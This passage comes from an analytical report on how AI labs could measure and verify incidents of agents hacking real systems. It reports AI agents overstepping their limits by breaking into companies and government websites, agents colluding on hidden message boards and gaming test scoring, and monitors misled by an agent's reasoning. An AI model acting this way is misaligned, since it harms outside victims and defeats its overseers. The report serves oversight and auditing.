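Contact rates should also be calculated using only the runs a lab can search. Lab B found 60 contacts in its searchable runs, or one in every 10,000. Dividing those 60 by all one million runs, including those with missing records, would give about one in 16,700 and make Lab B look safer than it was.

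The totals show three runs with intrusions but not how many victims there were. To find out, the coordinating body asks Labs A and B for the address of each affected system, the date and the contractor. One of Lab A's cases and Lab B's case involve the same company, so there are two victims. The two runs against that company came from the same contractor's exercise.

The coordinating body can now send a second, narrower query about that exercise. Lab C used it in February and has since deleted the transcripts, but the contractor may still have copies, so the query should go to the contractor as well.

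## How do you find a rare event in millions of logs, and what does the count prove?

All three labs in the invented example knew how many runs they had searched. Drug regulators who work from side-effect reports have no such number, so they use statistics that don't need one. Labs can usually use an ordinary rate, which is simpler, but it will mislead if the search missed cases or the denominator includes the wrong runs.

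### Drug reports have no denominator

A doctor who suspects that a drug caused liver failure may report it, but nobody reports the patients who took the drug without trouble, so twenty reports of liver failure could come from 2,000 patients or 2 million.

Disproportionality gets round this by comparing reports with other reports. Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, and 1,000 of them concern one drug:

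| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| This drug | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 98,800 | 99,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides liver failure's share of this drug's reports by its share of all other drugs' reports:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (20 / 1,000) / (200 / 99,000) ≈ 9.9

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

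ROR = (a × d) / (b × c) = (20 × 98,800) / (980 × 200) ≈ 10.1

The two are close because liver failure makes up a small share of the reports in both rows. They differ more when a reaction makes up a large share of a drug's reports.

A widely used rule flags a drug and reaction for review if there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2 and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts in the table are from what chance would produce, and here it is about 146. Analysts who use the ROR usually check that the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 1, and here the interval runs from about 6.3 to 16.

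These thresholds only help people decide which reports to look at first. A PRR of 9.9 does not mean the drug makes liver failure 9.9 times as likely. The ratio would also be high if the drug caused unusually few other reactions, or if publicity had prompted doctors to report liver failure.

Small counts can also make a coincidence look meaningful. Suppose a drug has only 10 reports in total, and one of them is for a reaction that accounts for 200 of the database's 100,000 reports. The expected number is 10 × 200 / 100,000, or 0.02, so a single report is 50 times the expected number. A database with thousands of drugs and reactions will contain many such coincidences.

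Bayesian methods deal with this by pulling each ratio towards 1, which means no association, and pulling harder when there are few reports. One common form of the information component (IC) adds a half to both numbers:

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

The single report's ratio falls from 50 to about 2.9 (1.5 / 0.52), which gives an IC of 1.5. The ratio for the 20 reports of liver failure, where 2.2 were expected, falls only from 9.1 to 7.6, which gives an IC of 2.9. Analysts usually flag a pair when the lower end of the IC's 95% interval is above zero, which is true here only for the pair with 20 reports.

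The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) has the same purpose. It uses the whole database to estimate how much these ratios normally vary, then adjusts each one accordingly. A common threshold is that the adjusted ratio's lower limit is at least 2.

A lab can calculate how often an event occurs in its logs by dividing cases by runs, so it doesn't need disproportionality analysis there. It would need it for complaints, because most users who have a problem never write in. Suppose 30 of 2,000 complaints about one model mention deleted files, compared with 60 of 20,000 complaints about the lab's other models. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 5, which would be a good reason to search that model's logs. For customers whose runs the lab does not store, complaints may be the only evidence. The comparison is weaker than in medicine because a lab may have only four or five models to compare.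 If two of them share a fault, each raises the comparison rate for the other and so lowers its PRR.

### Choosing the denominator

Incidence is the number of cases divided by the number of runs in which a case could have occurred. Anthropic found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about 4 per 100,000. After the wider search, it had found seven among 481 million, or about 1.5 per 100 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because the wider search included a huge number of transcripts from training and other work in which a break-in was much less likely, or impossible.

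Neither figure measures the rate in ordinary use. In the July runs, Anthropic had removed the models' usual security safeguards and told them to break into something. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack, so 4 per 100,000 is probably much too high for customer use. The lower figure may be too high or too low, because the 481 million transcripts were not a sample of customer use.

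A narrower denominator would be more useful to Irregular's other customers. Suppose 2,000 of the 141,006 runs used exercises with the open internet connection. The rate among those runs would be 3 per 1,000, and another lab could multiply that rate by its own number of runs of the same exercises to estimate how many cases to expect.

Counting runs also treats a two-minute task and a 30-hour one as equal. Epidemiologists often avoid this by counting person-years, and labs could count hours of agent work or actions. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found the real company. A lab that stopped every run after 500 actions would not have seen this attack, so its rate per run would have been lower even with the same model.

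### Repeated runs of one exercise

The usual formulas for uncertainty assume that runs are independent, which these were not. Four of the six runs in July were repeats of one exercise and attacked the same company. Treating all six as independent gives a 95% interval for the rate of about 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000. Counting the four repeats as one event leaves three cases and an interval of about 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000. Even those three may not be independent, because one contractor built all the environments where the incidents happened.

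The repeats may also have affected one another, because an agent that arrives after others have broken in is in a different situation from the first. Inside the real company's system, Opus 4.7 found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left.

Statisticians correct for repeats with a "design effect", equal to 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per exercise and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose the 141,006 runs came from about 1,410 exercises with 100 runs each, and ρ is only 0.05. The design effect is then 5.95, so the runs carry about as much information as 23,700 independent ones. A lab learns very little about the other exercises by running one of them another 10,000 times, so labs should report how many different exercises they searched as well as how many runs.

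### Coverage, sensitivity and searching in two stages

If cases are as common in the unsearched logs as in the searched ones, the expected number found is:

cases found = true cases × coverage × sensitivity

If a lab searches half its logs with a method that catches 90% of the cases in them, it will find 45% of all cases. A method that catches 99% would raise this to only 49.5%, but searching the other half with the original method would raise it to 90%.

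Most large searches need two stages. The first must be fast enough to run on every log and should pass along anything doubtful, because any case it discards never reaches the second, which is slower and more thorough. The overall sensitivity is the product of the two stages' sensitivities, so if the first catches 95% of cases and the second catches 80% of those, the search finds 76%.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that look for misbehaviour, measures two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of true cases that the monitor passes as harmless, or 1 minus the sensitivity. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. When cases are very rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true cases. Anthropic's first stage cut 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million. If the second stage had wrongly flagged one in a thousand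 of those, people would have had to read 9,200 transcripts to find seven. Without the first stage, they would have had to read 481,000.

Accuracy, the share of transcripts that a monitor labels correctly, is an almost useless measure here, because a monitor that never flagged anything would have mislabeled only seven of the 481 million transcripts.

Long runs produce more false alarms because many monitors judge one action at a time. If a monitor wrongly flags one action in a thousand, a harmless run of 2,000 actions has about an 86% chance of at least one flag. A look-back therefore needs a rule for flagging a whole run, such as a minimum number of flagged actions, and the lab should measure how often that rule is wrong.

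Anthropic's wider search found the four known incidents again, which is encouraging but a weak test of sensitivity. A method that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The four were also serious, and incidents Anthropic didn't already know about might look quite different.

### When a search finds nothing

METR (2026) wrote on August 31 that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. How reassuring that is depends mostly on how many runs the scan covered and how good it was at finding cases.

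Suppose the true rate is p and a perfect search covers n independent runs. The chance that it finds nothing is (1 − p)^n. To get a 95% upper limit on the rate, find the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". If a search of 100,000 runs finds nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. The upper limit rises to about 4.7/n if the search finds one case, and about 6.3/n if it finds two.

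A real search also misses cases. If it catches a share s of them, it finds cases at the rate p × s, and the limit becomes:

p ≈ 3 / (n × s)

In the last section's invented example, Lab C found no intrusions in the 50,000 runs it had kept. With perfect detection, its upper limit would be 3 in 50,000, or about one run in 16,700. Lab A's rate was one in 95,000, so Lab C could have found none and still have a rate more than five times Lab A's. If Lab C's search caught only 60% of cases, its limit rises to one in 10,000. Lab C had 300,000 runs in all, so at that limit it could have had as many as 30 intrusions, provided the deleted runs were like the ones it kept. If the runs were repeats of a few exercises, n should be the smaller number of effectively independent runs, which raises the limit again.

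The same formula gives the number of runs a lab would need to search to support a claim. If its search catches 80% of cases, the lab would need to search 3.75 million independent runs and find no cases to show that the rate is below one in a million.

Anthropic's wider search ruled out only further cases about as severe as the four already known, so the rule could put a limit on events that severe but not on milder ones.

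### Estimating what a search missed

The rule of three requires an estimate of the search's sensitivity, and one way to get it is to plant test cases. Before the search, someone outside the search team makes transcripts that contain the event and puts them among the real logs. If the search finds 80 of 100 planted cases, its sensitivity is about 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 87%. If the search also finds four real cases, the best estimate is five in total. Planted cases can also test coverage, but only if someone puts them where real logs are stored. If the lab feeds them straight to the monitor, it learns nothing about the logs that the search never opened.

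OpenAI and Anthropic already use such synthetic cases to test their offline monitoring, in which software reviews agents' work after it has happened. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, outsiders cannot judge from the published results how well this monitoring works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic transcripts, but a later filter may discard some of the flagged ones before a person sees them. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged on their own, which proves little if the employees noticed only obvious cases. In the changelog of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic also corrected its description of an earlier test, clarifying that the testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system and not the whole system.

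GovAI asks companies to publish the share of planted cases that reach human review and the share of those that reviewers then escalate. Both numbers are necessary because reviewers can miss cases too. GovAI also wants companies to report the share of outputs they monitor and how long they take to detect an attack. These measures work only if the planted cases resemble real ones, which is hard to ensure for a kind of event nobody has seen yet.

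Another method, capture-recapture, needs no artificial cases. Biologists developed it to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to check how complete disease registers are. Suppose a lab runs two separate searches. One reads transcripts and finds 12 cases. The other checks network records and finds 10, of which 8 are also among the 12. The transcript search found 8 of the network search's 10 cases, so its sensitivity is about 80%, and the estimated total is:

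N ≈ (12 × 10) / 8 = 15

The two searches found 14 different cases between them, so they probably missed about one.

This assumes that the searches are independent, and they seldom are. Both tend to find the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones, which makes the estimate too low. If there were another 15 cases of a kind that neither search could detect, the estimate would still be 15. Using two AI models to search the same transcripts would work poorly because the same text could mislead both. It would be better to search transcripts and network records separately, since an agent's explanation appears only in the transcripts.

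Anthropic's July search found three incidents, and its wider search found the same three plus one more, so the formula gives a total of four. This is only weak evidence that no incidents were missed, because both searches relied on AI models to review transcripts and could have missed the same cases. Capture-recapture is also unreliable with such small numbers, and it gives no estimate if the searches have no cases in common. A lab with two or three intrusions could apply it to contacts, the milder events in the invented example, because they are more common. Intrusions are probably easier to spot than contacts, but a lab should check this assumption with planted cases.

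### Which monitors would have caught Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the transcripts of the three incidents it had found in July. Its new live monitors, which it built after those incidents, caught the behaviour reliably. It also tested three systems with wider purposes:

- The cyber classifiers that come with released models such as Claude Fable 5 stop customers from using them for hacking.
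- Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding tool, checks each action before the agent carries it out.
- The offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards, looking mainly for sabotage but also for unusually reckless actions like these. A Claude model does the first reading and a second stage filters the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the details in an appendix.

| | Mythos 5 (malicious package) | Opus 4.7 (company with the same name) | Internal research model |
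|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged; probably missed | About 50% flagged during the attack; caught | Caught |
| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | About 50% flagged | No figure | Nothing flagged |

Despite their perfect score, the classifiers are of limited use for searching security tests because they do not separate attacks on real companies from attacks on fictional ones. They flagged the transcripts within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise, so they would flag nearly every run of this kind. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many before the model had reached the internet.

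Auto mode did badly on the research model's run, perhaps because the run looked like a normal exercise and Anthropic had told the monitor not to block normal exercises.

The offline monitor failed on the worst incident because Mythos 5's talk of a simulation misled it. It caught the research model's run only because the model eventually described the harm in its reasoning, and it flagged nothing when that reasoning was removed. Reviewers should therefore check each doubtful run with and without the model's reasoning and keep the run if either check raises a flag, though this will produce more false alarms.

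Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests a third reading. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of single actions from the incident, without anything that came before. The copies were much more likely than the original to take these results as evidence of a real system. A reviewer that checks some results in isolation might therefore avoid being misled by 30 hours of an agent's mistaken reasoning.

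OpenAI found that its monitors of models' reasoning were very effective at flagging activity from the Hugging Face incident. Tuning a monitor to a known incident, as OpenAI did for its review of past training runs, is a sensible way to find similar events. But if the monitor's sensitivity is measured on that same incident, the figure will overstate how well it detects other kinds of event.

Some transcripts may also be false. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of METR's report, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Reading the text alone would not be a reliable way to identify them.

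### How often AI reviewers are wrong

Three incidents are too few to estimate an error rate. Larger studies from 2026 mostly concern customer-service agents and similar systems, whose failures are more common and much milder than break-ins. But the AI reviewers in those studies do the same job.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) compared AI judges with human reviewers on conversations from a working transaction agent and found that the judges caught about one in five problems. It also cites Jain and colleagues, who in 2025 reported true-negative rates below 25%, meaning that judges recognised fewer than a quarter of the bad outputs they saw. The paper argues that a measured miss rate should be used to correct the reported figures, not just appear beside them. By that reasoning, a lab whose look-back finds four cases with a reviewer that catches one in five should report an estimate of about 20.

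*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied "false success", in which an agent says it has finished a task but the records show that it failed. It used 9,876 agent runs from one benchmark and 1,879 from another. AI judges were poor at spotting these cases. If people could read only the same number of flagged runs from each method, simple classifiers that weigh the words in a transcript found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. The classifiers also ran 3,300 times faster. They scored 0.83 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

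This supports a first stage that takes little compute, but labs could not copy it directly. These classifiers have to be fitted to one kind of task, and there were plenty of examples because false success made up almost half of the failures in some settings. Anthropic had only seven runs, and a classifier fitted to those would probably learn the details of Irregular's exercises.

Reviewers can also disagree about what a log shows. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested banking agents in 3,120 simulated episodes and used AI judges from two model families to label them, with a blind check by people. The agent broke a rule in 287 episodes. Both judges agreed that in 26.1% of these, or about 75, the agent's message denied the action it had just taken. The judge that applied the label more freely found 41.3%, or about 119. Two labs with identical agents could differ that much because they chose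 different reviewers. In a typical case, the agent processed a late withdrawal and then told the customer that the deadline had passed. A search of the messages alone would have recorded a correct refusal.

Labs could reduce these differences by giving all their reviewers the same set of labelled transcripts and publishing each reviewer's miss rate and false alarm rate. The set would need to include hard cases, and someone would have to keep it out of the models' training data.

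### Searching again every month

Labs that search their logs regularly will raise their risk of a false alarm, a problem vaccine researchers know well. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when used once, repeating it as data accumulate raises the chance of at least one to about 19% after ten looks and 32% after fifty. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses health-care organisations' records, can check a new vaccine every week, so it needs a method that accounts for repeated testing.

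One such method is the maximised sequential probability ratio test. At each look, analysts compare the number of cases so far (c) with the number they would expect if the vaccine caused no harm (μ). When c is larger than μ, they calculate:

LLR = c × ln(c / μ) − (c − μ)

They raise an alarm if this log-likelihood ratio (LLR) passes a limit, which they fix in advance so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole period is 5%, however often they look. If they plan to stop once ten cases would be expected, the limit is about 3.5. Suppose that early on they expect two cases. Six cases give an LLR of 2.6, which is too low for an alarm, but seven give 3.8, which is enough. An ordinary one-off test would have raised the alarm at six, so allowing for repeated looks requires one more case here.

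A lab could monitor contacts with outside systems in this way, calculating the expected number from the previous model's rate and the number of runs so far. It would learn fairly quickly if a new model made more contacts than the old one, without getting a false alarm every few months. It would have to recalculate the expected number whenever the mix of tasks changed. Intrusions don't need such a test, because one confirmed break-in is enough reason to act.

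### Why raw counts cannot rank labs

Suppose Lab D searched a million runs, reported ten cases, and caught 90% of the cases planted to test its search. Lab E searched 200,000 runs, reported three cases, and caught 30% of its planted cases. The corrected rates are 10 / (1,000,000 × 0.9), or about 1.1 per 100,000, for Lab D and 3 / (200,000 × 0.3), or 5 per 100,000, for Lab E. Lab E has the higher estimated rate even though it reported fewer cases. But the 95% intervals overlap, running from about 0.5 to 2 per 100,000 for Lab D and from about 1 to 15 for Lab E, which had only three cases. The figures therefore suggest a difference but do not establish one.

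The corrected rates also don't account for what the agents were doing. A lab that runs a lot of hacking exercises will have a higher rate than one whose agents mostly fill in spreadsheets, even if the agents would behave identically in the same task. Epidemiologists handle this kind of problem by comparing people of the same age, and labs could compare security tests with security tests. Running every lab's model through the same exercises the same number of times would be better still, although this would mainly measure the models, not how carefully each lab runs its own tests.

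Counting agents instead of incidents can by itself reverse a ranking of labs. Anthropic had four incidents in Irregular's exercises, and OpenAI had one, the attack on Hugging Face. But that attack involved about 700 agents, by noze's account, while Anthropic's four incidents involved seven in total.

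## How could outsiders tell whether a lab had searched properly?

All of these calculations rely on the lab's own figures, such as how many runs it searched and how many cases it found, so outsiders need a way to check those figures. In September 2026, several groups found traces of OpenAI's agents on public websites without the company's help. Evaluators have also begun working inside OpenAI and Anthropic, where they can read unpublished transcripts.

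### Traces on other people's websites

On September 4, researchers working with the Nightingale Collective published about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left on public websites, mostly on one little-used German-language wiki. According to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the agents were doing timed web searches and were supposed to read the internet without writing to it. They used the wiki to share answers and help one another cheat. The wiki's administrator had deleted many of the pages, but the researchers reconstructed them from the edit history.

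The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and about half of the accounts had names that referred to the company, Fortune (2026) reported. Anyone could have chosen those names, but internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on June 21, and the agents abruptly stopped posting the next day. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident and called it misalignment, meaning that the models had acted against their developer's intentions, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. OpenAI had known about the incident before the researchers published but disputed parts of their account, according to a Reuters report cited by Rigsby in *OpenAI Agents Break Out of Testing and Hijack German Wiki*.

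OpenAI and METR had published their final reports on the Hugging Face incident nine days earlier, and neither explicitly mentioned the wiki. They had some reason to leave it out, because the researchers believe a different group of agents was responsible. But if OpenAI found the posts in June, it detected the problem months before the public heard about it in September. Outsiders therefore need to check what a lab discloses as well as how well it searches.

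Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, looked for traces elsewhere, in the public records of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for security threats. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports tens of thousands of requests that apparently came from agents, with reasonably clear cases going back to March 6. Agents had also tried to hack three data providers while looking up ordinary statistics. Two of those attempts, including one against the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, matched the wiki agents' targets, tactics and timing. The researchers saw no sign that any attempt had succeeded, but warned that the records were incomplete.

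They were right to be cautious. On September 23, the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* that an agent had gained access to non-public government information. The public records probably included part of the same incident, but did not show how far the agents had got.

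A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported more cases, this time drawing partly on a Portuguese web archive. On June 17, agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including one crude and unsuccessful hacking attempt. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Almost all of those matched a single question from a public test of web research, which suggests nobody had asked the agents to hack anything. The researchers did not confidently attribute similar attempts against Canada's national archive to OpenAI, because their only evidence was similar tactics and timing. They found no sign that the agents had accessed private data, and the department told reporters it had seen no effect on its services.

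Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics startup, then spent 48 hours examining public data covering March to September 20. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that the firm counted 55 websites from which agents had taken data, including those of the FBI and the Mayo Clinic. Most of the data was public. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, also found that agents had reached unreleased test versions of some sites. Some records were missing or inaccessible, so the team could not rule out that agents had accessed sensitive data. The team started from activity that others had already attributed to OpenAI, so its count is not independent evidence of who ran the agents.

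OpenAI's own count was higher. By September 26 it had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). In July it had written of "a small number of cases" and "a few accounts". These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the July one concerned accounts that models had accessed and the September one may include much milder events. But anyone relying on the July update would have badly underestimated how many outsiders were involved. It is also unclear how many of these organisations OpenAI had identified before other people began publishing.

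Public traces cannot replace a search of the logs. They don't show the total number of agent runs, so outsiders can't calculate how often incidents happen, and they exist only where a website kept a record and made it public. They also leave out the agents' reasoning and browser history, a weakness of incident reporting that Ezell and colleagues pointed out in 2025. The wiki researchers could not tell whether the agents were being trained or tested.

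Outsiders cannot link every trace to a particular developer or operator. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a running list, has October cases involving models from other developers, including Grok 4.5, and one in which both the model and its operator are unknown. Even if outsiders can identify a model, someone other than its developer may have been running it, in which case the developer may have no logs to search.

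### METR's investigations

Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access in unusual detail. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

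They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying less to steal the answers than to learn how their test was scored so that they could fool the scoring.

OpenAI chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with METR on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, any attacks on other targets and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. METR's team also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and was not asked to confirm it (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). METR's report is therefore good evidence about one week in July but very little evidence about the rest of OpenAI's logs. Several OpenAI researchers told the team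 that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. A look-back should follow leads like this, but METR had no mandate to do so.

Within its scope, METR checked whether it had the right transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main board, including some from the first set. METR then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the run that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity, though parts of many transcripts were missing.

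This tests coverage well because the board is a separate record from the transcripts, and it needs only a small sample. If all 100 messages had matched, the missing share would be no more than about 3%, by the rule of three.

METR was less sure of what it had read. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team relied on AI agents to analyse them. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free computing credits for this, though METR took no payment. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and they made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. METR saw no case of them lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. A model from another company would at least have had no part in the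 incident, although OpenAI might have refused to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It covers all four of Anthropic's incidents and runs for eight weeks, with the option to extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. METR could therefore look for cases that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic found the fourth incident before the investigation began, while gathering transcripts for METR. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

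### Evaluators who stay

METR began both of its investigations only after incidents had become known. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception and sabotage, wants evaluators to work inside labs with the same access as employees.

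Anthropic announced something close to this on October 15. Six METR staff members now work in its offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its evaluators are not supposed to own shares in the company or depend on it for money. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions.

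These redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the supporting evidence. Readers knew what was missing but had to take METR's word for what it showed. A look-back should need fewer redactions, because the number of runs in which an agent broke into something would not help a competitor much, although an explanation of how training had caused the behaviour might.

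OpenAI announced its own programme with four outside organisations on November 16. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the company's controls, including when OpenAI's staff use them. Transluce has six weeks to review the company's internal alignment tests. The other two are METR and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

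| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Assessors at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three people for six days | Six people | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Access to logs | Transcripts that OpenAI supplied | Similar to an employee's | Limited to the agreed scope |
| Right to publish | Yes, on seven agreed questions | Yes, with no veto | Yes, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
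| What the lab can redact | Anything not public | Anything not public (October assessment) | Confidential information |
| Right to describe the limits | Scope and terms | Whether redactions affected the findings | Apollo can explain its conditions and limits |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors, particularly as nobody had forced OpenAI to hire any, but concluded that the company had not met Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with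 outside auditors or evaluators.

An evaluator with a fixed list of datasets would probably have missed Anthropic's January incident, as the company's own search did, but one who could browse the company's storage might have found it. Look-backs are not the main purpose of either programme, although Apollo's work on internal use could easily include one.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them which logs exist and what is wrong with them. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over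 AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was how communication with METR was handled, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company can have good reasons to control what sensitive information even an approved evaluator receives. But whatever the real reason for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to mention a forgotten set of logs. Anthropic's staff have written permission to share confidential information with METR for its investigation, and similar permission elsewhere would remove much of the doubt. OpenAI's protocols for its November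 pilot include a section on discussions with employees.

### Why a lab might look less hard

A lab that searches its logs may create evidence against itself. If it finds a break-in, the victim may sue, and the lab may be legally required to report it. The news may also put off customers. A more defensible reason for silence is that details of an unfixed flaw could help attackers. If competitors say nothing, a lab that discloses what it found may look like the only one with a problem.

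A lab also has selfish reasons to disclose. It can explain the incident in its own words, and it may limit the damage by warning victims early. Anthropic's July report mostly shaped how people discussed its first three incidents. OpenAI did not have that advantage with the wiki, where the researchers' page carries the summary "OpenAI noticed and said nothing."

Whether a lab discloses an incident depends largely on how likely outsiders are to find out. Suppose disclosure would cost the lab $10 million in lost business and legal fees, and being caught hiding the incident would cost $40 million. If the lab considers only money, hiding the incident is cheaper on average if the chance of being caught is below 25%. Researchers who search public websites raise that chance, but only for agents that leave public traces. An agent that copies a private database may leave none, and at least two of the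 organisations in Anthropic's July findings had not noticed the break-ins. Labs therefore have the least financial incentive to disclose incidents of this kind, which outsiders are unlikely to find.

Evaluators face a related pressure, because a lab can stop inviting them. METR acknowledged in a footnote to its OpenAI report that worry about discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders had affected its judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Most auditors would probably be less candid about this pressure, which will remain as long as access is voluntary.

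### What a believable look-back would publish

To let outsiders judge its search, a lab would need to publish at least four things:

- **The logs it searched and the logs it did not.** This means the number of runs of each type, the dates they cover and the reason for every gap, including logs it had deleted and those held by contractors.
- **The case definition.** The lab should include the date it wrote the definition, any later changes and the level of severity below which it did not count events.
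- **The measured sensitivity.** It should report the two shares of planted cases that GovAI asks for, with an uncertainty range for each.
- **The results of an outside recheck.** The outsiders should choose the sample themselves and be free to publish how often they disagreed with the lab.

Anthropic's wider search partly meets this standard. The company published the total number of transcripts, the main types and an outline of its two-stage method, but no sensitivity figure or count of milder events. METR could use its access to do the outside recheck.

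Outsiders would learn more from rechecking selected runs than from rechecking a purely random sample. They could select runs where a case is most likely, such as security tests with internet access, and runs that the software flagged but a person dismissed. If they instead reread a random 3,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's second stage and found no missed cases, the rule of three implies that as many as one in 1,000 could still contain one, or about 9,200 transcripts.

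Outsiders can also check a lab's search against attacks that left public traces. Suppose they know of 50 websites that the lab's agents have attacked, and the lab independently finds 40 of them. The search's sensitivity is then about 80% for attacks that leave public traces, though it may be lower for others. The lab must finish its search before it sees the list, or it could look up the 50 sites. But the owners of those sites need a warning immediately, and they may well contact the lab. The outsiders could warn the owners first and give the lab only a week or two to hand over its results before they publish the list.

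## Who could order every lab to look?

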